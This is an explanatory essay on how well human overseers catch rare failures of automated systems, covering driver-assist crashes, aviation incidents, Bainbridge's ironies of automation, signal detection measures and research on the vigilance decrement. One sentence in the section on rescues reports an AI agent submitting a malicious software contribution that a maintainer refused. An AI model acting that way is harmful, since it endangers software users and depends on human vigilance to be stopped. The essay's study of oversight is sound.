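# Human-in-the-loop as a fail-safe: how well people catch the rare errors of automated systems

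## What a human backstop has to do

A *human backstop* is a person who is there to notice when an automated system fails and to prevent or limit the harm. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have relied on human oversight for decades, and lawmakers now extend it to artificial intelligence. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) counts over forty government policies that require a person to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when risks call for it.

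A crash in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024 shows the human backstop's role in an everyday setting. A man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E at night on Interstate 10 using BlueCruise, Ford's system for hands-free driving on mapped highways. BlueCruise steers and controls the speed, while the driver must watch the road and take over when the automation fails. Engineers call this Level 2, or partial, automation. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in its lane, and the Honda's driver died.

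The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and found that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). Yet the road was straight and lit, the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds, and another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid it moments earlier. The Ford's driver was using the central screen for directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and his final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The car's driver-monitoring system had alerted him for looking away 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. But a forward glance of 0.2 seconds is enough to reset its timer, and the software classed him as attentive during the final five seconds.

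### Edge cases and silent errors

An *edge case* is a situation so rare or strange that nobody designed, trained or tested the system for it. A stopped car is familiar to a human driver, but it lay outside what the Ford's engineers had provided for. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from traffic ahead, does not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this rule because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped cars, and braking hard for an overpass endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, stays available at such speeds but requires high confidence from radar and camera together. Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they did not expect the current generation of these systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night. In a similar earlier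 crash, in Culver City, California, in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot struck a stationary fire truck after the vehicle ahead had moved out of the lane. The NTSB named the driver's inattention and overreliance among the causes.

Rule-based systems have this weakness because someone must write down the relevant conditions in advance, and no list covers them all. The Ford rule works for the many harmless stationary objects but fails for the few that are cars.

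Systems that learn from data have a similar weakness for a different reason. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over a large set of examples, and a situation that accounts for one example in 100,000 barely affects that average. Testing on the same mixture of cases does not reveal the weakness, because a model that fails every time the situation occurs but is right about everything else still scores 99.999%. Developers can collect more examples only of the rare situations they have thought of. Conditions also change after a system goes into use, so a model can become less accurate even if no one alters it.

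The San Antonio failure was also a *silent error*, meaning a wrong output with no warning or visible sign of failure. The car held its lane and speed as it would have on an empty road. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. According to its recorded data, radar and camera registered the nearer car as stationary only 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to trigger braking. The software requested a collision warning at most 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react.

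### Where the person stands

Designers can put the person at different points in the process, and the choice determines what the person has to notice.

A person *in the loop* must approve each action before it takes effect, like a physician who signs off on a diagnosis proposed by software. The approver looks at every case, but often with the system's recommendation already in view, and may follow it instead of examining the evidence (automation bias). A person *on the loop* watches while the system acts and may step in, as the BlueCruise driver was supposed to do. A silent error triggers no alarm, so the watcher has to notice it unaided, and people detect fewer rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement). Some designers instead leave the person free for other work until the system sends a request. This relies on *deferral*, in which the system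 hands over cases where its confidence is low, so it offers no protection when the system computes high confidence in a wrong answer.

These labels describe when a person enters the process, but not how much the person can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts the arrangements by the person's influence and illustrates them with a route planner. Under "trivial monitoring", the program presents one route, which the driver takes or ignores. Under "endpoint action", the driver picks from several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient. Under "involved interaction", the driver says they want to visit a sibling, and the program asks about dates, luggage and companions before it proposes a route, a train or a different day. An official who must approve every output but can only accept or refuse it is in the loop by the usual definition,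 yet contributes nothing to the content of the decision.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction gives the person the most chances to find a fault before it reaches the output, but makes it harder to predict and explain how the process unfolds. Their argument is about what a design permits, and a person with many opportunities to object may use none of them. How often that happens cannot be determined by formal analysis of the design.

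### Four steps, multiplied

For a person to stop a failure under any of these arrangements, four things have to happen. The person notices that something is off, understands what it is, decides to override the system, and acts while action still helps. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point when they write that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that action is due and the control to carry it out. The share of failures caught is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on success at the steps before it (the vertical bar reads "given"):

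P(caught) = P(notice) × P(understand | notice) × P(override | notice, understand) × P(act in time | notice, understand, override)

Suppose, for illustration, that a person notices 70% of failures, understands 80% of those noticed, decides to override in 80% of those understood, and then acts in time in 70% of those cases. The person stops 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.31, or 31%, of failures and lets 69% through, although no single step looks bad. A better display that raised noticing from 70% to 95% would increase the share stopped only to 43%. To stop 90% of failures with four equally reliable steps, the person would have to succeed at each step more than 97% of the time.

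The formula is exact, but filling it with numbers from separate experiments is risky because the steps affect each other. Someone who notices a failure late has less time to act, and a failure that is easy to notice is often easy to understand too. An experiment that times participants' reactions to an obvious failure measures the last step under favourable conditions.

In San Antonio, the process failed at the first step. The NTSB judged the driver's final 0.2-second glance too short to detect the Honda and begin to avoid it. In Philadelphia, speeding cut the time available for all four steps. The Ford was doing about 71 mph in a 45 mph work zone. At that speed, the stopped car would have been in view for about 5 seconds even with no traffic in between, compared with 7.9 seconds at the speed limit. The driver had also been drinking and was probably using her phone, so more time alone might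 not have saved anyone.

### The cost of stepping in

A person can also intervene unnecessarily or make mistakes when intervening. Just before the Philadelphia crash, a driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the same stopped cars, lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Gaube and colleagues cite research in which human oversight introduced inaccuracies and biases. Their highest standard for oversight is what they call synergy, where the person corrects the system's errors and leaves its sound outputs alone, well enough that the two together outperform either one alone.

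That is demanding, as another illustrative calculation shows. A system that errs in 1% of cases makes 100 errors in 10,000, and the person in the example above catches 31 of them. If that person also wrongly overrides more than 31 of the 9,900 correct outputs, about 0.3%, the pair makes more errors than the machine would have made alone. This threshold changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a missed failure does a hundred times the damage of a needless override, the person can wrongly override up to 31% of the correct outputs before the backstop does more harm than good. A needless override does little harm when a driver brakes for a shadow on an empty road, but it may do a great deal when a physician overrules a correct diagnosis. Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the combined system of person and machine, because adding a person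 creates problems that neither has alone.

### Telling failures from false alarms

A person may catch few failures because they cannot tell a failing system from a working one, or because they can tell but demand strong evidence before saying so. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two explanations.

A *hit* is a failure that the person reports, a *miss* is a failure that the person lets pass, and a *false alarm* is a report of failure when the system is working properly. The hit rate is the share of failures that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the person reports as failures. The hit rate covers three of the four steps (noticing, understanding and deciding), so in the example it is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.45. It does not include whether the person then acts in time.

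*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the model behind these measures. Each time observers look for a signal, they form an impression, such as how wrong a scan looks. The strength of the impression varies, but it is greater on average when a signal is present. Observers report a signal whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, called the *response criterion*.

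*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average impression with a signal and the average without one, in units of standard deviation. A value of 0 means that the observer cannot tell the two apart. The measure c gives the position of the threshold relative to a neutral point midway between the two averages. A positive c means that the observer is reluctant to report a signal, and a negative c that the observer reports readily. Both follow from the two rates once z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, has converted each rate into standard deviations (z of 0.5 is 0, and z of 0.84 is about 1):

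d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Stanislaw and Todorov work through an example in which an observer has a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so sensitivity (d′) is 2 and the threshold (c) is −0.5. If the same observer becomes stricter and raises c to +1, sensitivity is still 2, but the hit rate drops to 0.50 and the false-alarm rate to about 0.02. The observer now misses half of all signals, despite being just as able to tell them from noise.

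Ford's engineers faced the same trade-off with the car's sensors. The collision warning triggers at a lower level of certainty than emergency braking because a needless chime does less harm than a needless emergency stop. Lowering a threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms. Only greater sensitivity, meaning a better ability to tell hazards from harmless events, reduces both.

The remedy for missed errors depends on whether the observer's criterion is at fault or the observer cannot see the error. Radiologists were once troubled to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers traced part of the disagreement to different criteria, and instructors then taught radiologists to go through all the images with a lenient criterion first and re-examine the positive ones with a strict one. This advice does little for an observer who cannot see the abnormality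 at all.

These measures have limits, especially for rare failures. Changes in the criterion leave d′ unchanged only if the impressions are normally distributed with equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. The hit rate is also hard to estimate from only a few failures. A participant who encounters one failure in an hour of monitoring has a hit rate of 0 or 1, which makes z infinite, so experimenters usually have to pool participants or stage failures far more often than a reliable system would produce them.

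## The argument for keeping people as a backup, and its central difficulty

The argument for keeping people as a backup is that they and automated systems tend to go wrong on different cases, so a person should catch much of what the system misses. Automated systems are brittle, meaning they work well under the conditions their designers prepared for but can fail abruptly outside them. People improvise and apply what they know from one setting to another.

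The conclusion follows only if all of these premises hold and people keep the abilities that make them a good backup once their job is to watch a machine. Advocates seldom state this last assumption, and psychologists doubted it from the start.

### From Fitts's list to the fail-safe

The modern form of the argument goes back to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), written for the US Air Navigation Development Board. The report listed six things people did better than the machines of the day: detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. It listed machines as better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly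 and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

The psychologists described human flexibility as insurance against complete breakdown in an emergency. They argued that a machine tries only as many solutions as its designer planned for, while an experienced controller facing an unprecedented emergency can draw on similar emergencies he has seen or heard about. As an example, they said that automatic telephone dial systems had broken down completely under the load of a disaster, when human switchboard operators could have got at least some calls through. They acknowledged that they had only "informed opinions" to support this comparison.

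In the same chapter, Fitts and his co-authors argue against relying on people as monitors. People who are inactive for long periods become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. A controller also cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without knowing the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. They concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. They wanted equipment to serve as the backstop by making it impossible for anyone to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

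Later writers mostly adopted the first half of this advice. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why policymakers put a person into an automated process, including the "resilience role", in which the person limits the harm when the system malfunctions or breaks down. Their example is a pilot who takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive. They distinguish this from the corrective role, in which a person checks for everyday errors or adjusts a sound general recommendation to an individual case.

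In debates about weapons, the same idea is called the human fail-safe. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, devoted a chapter to it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Big Think's article *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea* repeats his example of brittleness, an alarm clock set for p.m. instead of a.m. The clock follows its instruction exactly, but any person would know that the instruction was wrong. Scharre distinguishes the fail-safe from two other human roles, the operator without whom the weapon cannot function and the moral agent who judges whether to use it. He expects automation to take over much of the operator's work, leaving people free for the other two roles.

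Scharre's model is a highly automated weapon that could engage targets unsupervised but, under current doctrine, needs a person to authorise each one. According to *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, a critique of his position, he also thinks that arrangements in which the person is merely on the loop may become more common, and even necessary, as autonomous systems speed up combat. If so, the pace that makes a fail-safe most desirable would also remove the authorisation step, leaving a supervisor to spot the error unaided.

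### Rescues, and why they give no success rate

The most famous rescue took place on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of the Soviet Union's satellite early-warning system. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly have consisted of five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

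Petrov's decision supports the argument because he used knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which no satellite sensor could supply. But his task was easier in one respect than that of the driver in San Antonio, because the Soviet system's alarm got his attention and he only had to doubt it.

Qantas Flight 72 is closer to the nosedive that Crootof and colleagues have in mind. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330 was cruising towards Perth with 315 people on board when one of its data units began to send false values for the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight-control software acted on them and twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The pilots, who had only seconds to respond, regained control, worked through contradictory warnings and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dives to software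 that could not handle several false spikes in the data 1.2 seconds apart, which was an edge case in the strict sense.

Flight crews also do much routine work of this kind. A working group that reviewed cockpit automation for the US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about one in five normal flights. In software development, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a maintainer had refused a malicious contribution from an AI agent, and it remarked on how much had depended on human vigilance.

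Comparisons of decisions made with and without a person are harder to find, but Crootof and colleagues describe one from Michigan. The state's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to identify benefit fraud. For a time, the program accused people and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. The reviewers seem to have helped a great deal, although they may have received different kinds of cases, and they still let many false accusations through.

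We can't tell from these rescues how often a human backstop works. The success rate is the number of rescues divided by the number of times a system failed with a person in place to catch it, including the times when nobody noticed. Ten known rescues could come from twelve failures or from a thousand. Even if Petrov's case were a random draw from all such failures, one success in one attempt would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%.

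The known cases of people catching or missing automated errors are far from a random sample. In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused the software of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max to push the nose down repeatedly on a flight to Jakarta. The crew disabled the electric trim, which the software was using to lower the nose, and landed safely. The next morning the same thing happened to another crew in the same aircraft, and it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. If the second crew had also coped, hardly anyone outside the airline would have heard of the first. Accident files are biased towards failures, since investigators open them only after the human backup has failed.

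The cockpit figure of one in five is a share of flights rather than of errors. Most malfunctions are minor, and many trigger a warning light or a message. The figure is good evidence that airliners depend on people for work the automation does not do, but it can't be used to estimate how often a crew would detect a silent error. It also leaves out cases where a crew made matters worse.

### Bainbridge's ironies

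In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the people in these stories may not be representative of those who later hold the same jobs. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with examples from the flight deck. The paper is under five pages long and presents an argument about what automation does to a job, with no experiment of its own.

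A designer who regards the operator as unreliable may try to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. Designers also cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they may come with little support because nobody planned them as a job.

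The operator is left with two tasks, monitoring the automatic system and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it goes wrong. Bainbridge cites wartime and post-war research on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the system, but the operator is unlikely to notice if the alarm fails after working for a long time. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

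A deeper difficulty is that even a perfectly attentive operator cannot verify certain decisions as the computer makes them. The plant uses a computer for these decisions because it makes them faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls the operator's monitoring task impossible. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nothing looks unusual until the process is beyond control.

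Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator adjusting a process by hand makes few movements and brings it smoothly to the new level, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After years of monitoring, the expert may control the plant like a beginner, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need above-average skill when their own has declined. Later experiments have measured this loss of skill.

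Operators lose their knowledge of the plant in the same way, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must suddenly step in hasn't had that preparation and acts on minimal information.

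She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. Some operators apparently saw the problem too. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training, because operators get no practice from the work itself. Simulators can reproduce only faults that someone has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence in the system.

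The argument against human backstops is stronger the less often the system needs a person. An airline pilot who deals with a malfunction every few flights keeps some practice in diagnosis, whereas a supervisor whose system fails once in several years has almost none. The argument also applies less to people like Petrov, an engineer who knew his system's weaknesses, than to a car owner whose only training is a manual.

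### The trap, and the reply

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers have unwittingly created the problem that Bainbridge described. Engineers turned Fitts's comparison into the slogan "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At", or MABA-MABA. The *MABA-MABA trap* is the belief that adding a person where the machine is weak gives the strengths of both. The combination may just as well have a slow person where it needs speed and a rigid program where it needs judgement. People also change how they work when they have a machine, so how well they perform alone is a poor predictor of how well they perform with it.

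An accident can look like human error when the people meant to act as a backup lacked the information they needed. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff responding to mechanical failures took actions that uncovered the reactor core. One instrument showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Boeing at first blamed the pilots when two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the new flight-control software, so the pilots' training materials contained too little about it. Boeing had also considered and rejected a warning light that would have alerted pilots to the software's existence.

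Most critics of the list conclude that engineers should design the person and the machine together, rather than remove the person. The human-factors researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods argue that giving a task to a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated ones, rather than replacing a human weakness. They ask how to turn automation into a good team player instead of asking who should do what. Crootof and colleagues apply the idea to law, calling for regulation of the combined system. Bainbridge also proposed changes to the machine, including making automatic systems fail obviously. She accepted that people have no place in the response to faults that do their damage within seconds and without warning. For these she wanted a reliable automatic response, and if none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should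 build the plant.

De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend Fitts against the joint-design reply in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They object that theories of teamwork between people and machines are hard to prove wrong and give no explicit answer to whether a given task should be automated. They also point out that the 1951 report already contained warnings about loss of skill and about people taking over from failed machines, so its critics were attacking a cruder position than the one it took. Fitts himself, however, in 1962 called the effort to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

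Collaboration can itself make performance worse. In a study Bainbridge cites, a computer aid had this effect because the operators still made the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer as well. Supporters of collaboration favour the example of "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, recommends it to militaries as a model. Crootof and colleagues say only that such teams beat people and programs playing alone "for at least some time". Chess is also an odd model for a backstop, because the person in a centaur team works on every move, while a backstop may wait months for something to do.

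### The premises in 2025 and 2026

Fitts and his colleagues qualified their list by saying that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do, and several of the entries have since become less reliable. De Winter and Dodou observed that by 2011 machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and that statistical prediction was competing with human judgement. They still saw improvisation and understanding the bigger picture as human work.

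The premise that automated systems are brittle holds better for some machines than for others. Crootof and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even the most advanced AI systems fail quickly when the task or context changes slightly. That no longer describes the leading general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026, which write programs, interpret documents and revise their plans on tasks that nobody specified in advance. But it still fairly describes much of the narrower automation that people have to back up every day. The Ford in San Antonio, for example, could not reliably brake for a stationary car at motorway speed at night.

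The claim that people do better on unfamiliar cases is less certain when the case is unfamiliar to the person as well as the machine. Crootof and colleagues argue that a driver who has never seen a kangaroo would still steer around one at night. She can do so because she knows about animals, roads and collisions, so the case is only partly new to her. Much of the human advantage has come from having wider experience than the program, and it shrinks as developers train models on a wider range of material. When a situation is strange to the person too, as the instrument readings at Three Mile Island were, the human record is mixed. It is no longer safe to assume that a person will outperform a leading model on a case that is new to both. Someone has to measure this for the task in question, under the conditions the person would face in service, where they would be out of practice, brought in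 late and given only a short briefing.

People's knowledge of the situation at hand is a more durable advantage. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can see that the estimate does not apply. A more intelligent program would make the same mistake if nobody had entered that fact. The advantage depends on the person having information that the system lacks, so it shrinks as organisations connect AI systems to more of their records.

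The premise that people and machines make different errors can distort a calculation more than the argument's other premises. Suppose a machine errs on 1% of cases and a person working alone errs on 5% of the same cases. If the errors are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of cases, or 5 in 10,000. Now suppose the cases the machine gets wrong are often hard for people too, and the person errs on half of them. Both then fail on 50 in 10,000 cases, ten times as many, although neither has become less accurate overall. This requires a correlation of only about 0.2 between the two sets of errors.

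There are reasons to expect a machine and its human reviewer to make some of the same errors. Fog, glare and poor records make a case harder for both. Crootof and colleagues note that models reproduce the errors and biases in the human-produced material they learn from, and the reviewer may share these. Automation bias adds to the overlap because the machine's error leads the reviewer to make the same one.

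Improving a machine can therefore make the human check less effective and still make the combined system safer. For example, if a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and a person catches half, 50 remain. Suppose an improved version makes only 20 errors in the same number of cases, but they are subtler and the person has had less practice, so the person catches only 4. The 16 that remain are about a third as many as before, but more than the 10 that would be expected if the person still caught half.

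## How attention declines during long periods of monitoring

Bainbridge warned that even a motivated operator cannot keep paying attention to an uneventful display for much more than half an hour. The warning goes back to a problem in the Second World War, when British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching their radar for the blips that marked German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews published by the US National Academies, the operators were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

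### Mackworth's Clock Test

Mackworth reduced the radar operator's job to watching a six-inch pointer move around a blank white dial. The pointer moved one step every second, but occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Participants' only task was to report these double jumps.

Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes. A modern computer version, Millisecond's *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test*, replaces the pointer with a red dot that moves around a ring of 100 white dots and skips 12 times in half an hour. At these rates, one step in every 100 to 150 is a signal. The jump is easy to see for anyone watching for it, so misses reflect attention more than eyesight.

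Some participants watched the clock for one hour and others for two hours without a pause. The proportion of jumps they detected fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, and then declined more slowly for the remainder of the two hours. A third group took a half-hour break between two half-hour sessions, and their performance recovered completely after the break.

In another version of the experiment, participants watched the clock for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. Listening for the phone made them worse at watching the clock. After an hour they received their only message, which encouraged them to try harder, and their detection rate rose sharply. Mackworth told another group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals, but this warning made no difference.

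*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University in Canada, treats the phone call as a useful interruption. A phone call does not rest the eyes, so tired eyesight can't be the main reason for the decline. The review also notes that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling participants how well they were doing helped, and amphetamines helped for a short time.

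### How soon the decline begins

Later experiments confirmed the pattern with many other tasks. Teichner compared dozens of vigilance studies in the early 1970s and found that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the same curve in more recent work, with a steep early fall followed by a plateau or a gentler slope. A supervisor 40 minutes into a watch may therefore be nearly as unreliable as one two hours in, at least until lack of sleep makes things worse.

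The decline sets in faster when the task is demanding. In 1963, Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found that their performance worsened from the first signal onward. When Nuechterlein and colleagues showed participants a stream of blurred digits and asked them to report each zero, the decline appeared within minutes. The decline also tends to be steeper when harmless events follow each other quickly, because the observer has to inspect each one. People can rest briefly between events that come at regular intervals, and performance got worse when experimenters made the timing irregular.

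People perform better and more consistently when signals are stronger or last longer, although extending a signal beyond about four seconds brings no further improvement. Practice can also help. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained participants over several hundred trials until they recognised the target without effort, and their performance did not decline during the session.

In some complex tasks, performance declines little or not at all. Adams and colleagues had people spend several hours monitoring between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment. Detection hardly fell over time, but the participants missed many signals throughout.

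As a watch goes on, people also respond more slowly to the signals they detect. In a two-hour air traffic control simulation, 52 men and women took longer and longer to notice changes in the labels on a screen. Jenkins found in 1958 that people detected signals best and made the fewest false reports when they were also responding fastest to a separate light. This suggests that the slowing and the misses have a common cause. A detection rate alone can hide the slowing, because a late response still counts as a hit. At the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, a driver who reacts half a second later travels another 17 metres before responding.

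### Do people see less or report less?

Early researchers mostly counted hits and ignored false alarms, as the British psychologist Donald Broadbent admitted at a symposium in 1961. He cited studies by Colquhoun in which false alarms changed in step with hits. When both decline together, people may have adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal while still seeing the signals as well as before.

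Suppose a monitor reports 80% of failures at the start of a watch and 65% later on, while false alarms fall from 5% to 2% of the sound cases. The formulas for sensitivity and the response criterion give:

Start: d′ = 0.842 − (−1.645) = 2.49, and c = −½ (0.842 − 1.645) = 0.40

Later: d′ = 0.385 − (−2.054) = 2.44, and c = −½ (0.385 − 2.054) = 0.83

Sensitivity has barely changed, but the criterion has become much stricter. If the monitor returned to the original criterion, the hit rate would go back to 79% and the false-alarm rate would be about 5%.

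If hits fall to 65% but false alarms stay at 5%, d′ drops from 2.49 to 2.03, which means the monitor has become worse at telling failures from sound cases. To catch 80% of failures again, the monitor would have to be more willing to report, which would raise false alarms to about 12% of sound cases, up from 5%.

The first researchers to make this calculation got different results. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found in 1963 and again in 1965 that people became stricter about what they reported as a signal, but their sensitivity did not fall. Jane Mackworth and Taylor (1963) asked people to report brief pauses in the smooth movement of a clock hand and found that sensitivity consistently fell. In 1977 John Swets, who had helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further applications of it, half of them in industry. People consistently adopted a stricter criterion, which often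 accounted for the entire drop in hits. Where sensitivity fell measurably, it fell by around 20%.

To explain the conflicting results, Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity declines when observers have to compare each event with a remembered standard and the events come quickly. In one of his experiments, participants heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some had to detect a tone in a burst of noise, so each sound contained all the information they needed. Others heard a tone every time and had to report when it was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms declined in every group, but d′ declined only among those who compared loudness at the faster rate.

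See and colleagues (1995) found that the loss of sensitivity was more widespread. They combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and measured how much sensitivity fell between the first and last periods of each watch, relative to the unexplained variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and the great majority of conditions showed some loss. The size of the loss depended on the combination of task features. When people had to compare a physical signal with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest event rate to about 1.0 at the fastest. When the signal was a physical change and all the information was present at once, a faster rate slightly reduced the predicted loss.

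In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many such losses might be an artefact. In easy tasks, participants make almost no false alarms even at the start. If they then become stricter about what they report, hits can fall but false alarms can barely fall any further, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity.

This distortion can make sensitivity appear to fall when only the criterion has changed. If an observer's true d′ stays at 3.5 while the criterion rises from 0.8 in one period to 1.3 in the next, the hit rate falls from 83% to 67% and the true false-alarm rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. With only 100 harmless events in each period, the most likely number of false alarms is zero both times. Because z of zero is infinite, researchers often substitute half a false alarm, a rate of 0.5%. The estimated d′ then drops from 3.53 to 3.03.

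Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named household objects. A second group also saw occasional words for animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. These lures produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared only targets and lures, they found a stricter criterion but no loss of sensitivity. Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the argument had serious theoretical and methodological problems, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the literature. For instance, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in conditions where most participants made many false alarms.

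### Lapses

A monitor who is looking away or thinking about something else reports nothing, whatever the machine is doing. Jerison and Pickett proposed in 1963 that such *lapses* of attention might cause the decline. During a lapse the monitor makes neither hits nor false alarms, and the usual formulas cannot distinguish lapses from the other two causes. The following table shows three ways a monitor's hit rate could fall from 80% to 65%.

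| What has changed | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of the watch) | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| The monitor demands more evidence | 65% | 2% | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The monitor discriminates less well | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 0.63 |
| The monitor is inattentive 19% of the time | 65% | 4% | 2.13 | 0.68 |

In the last row, the monitor's perceptiveness and willingness to report are unchanged during the other 81% of the time. But an analyst who had only the hit and false-alarm rates would conclude that sensitivity had fallen and the criterion had risen.

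McCarley and Yamani (2021) distinguished the three causes by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people detected it at each level. The curve becomes flatter if observers discriminate less well, and shifts towards stronger signals if they demand more evidence. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an observer whose attention has lapsed misses even the most obvious signals. They found credible evidence of all three changes between the early and late parts of a watch.

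Later studies using the same method have mostly found two of these changes, the stricter criterion and the lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues report that only these two have proved robust. In one large experiment, participants judged the direction of an arrow and pressed a different key if it was slightly out of line. The original analysis used A′, a common substitute for d′, and found a highly significant loss of sensitivity. When Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed the data with the curve-fitting method in 2022, they found evidence of lapses instead. Simulations by McCarley and colleagues had already shown that A′ falls when the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity is constant.

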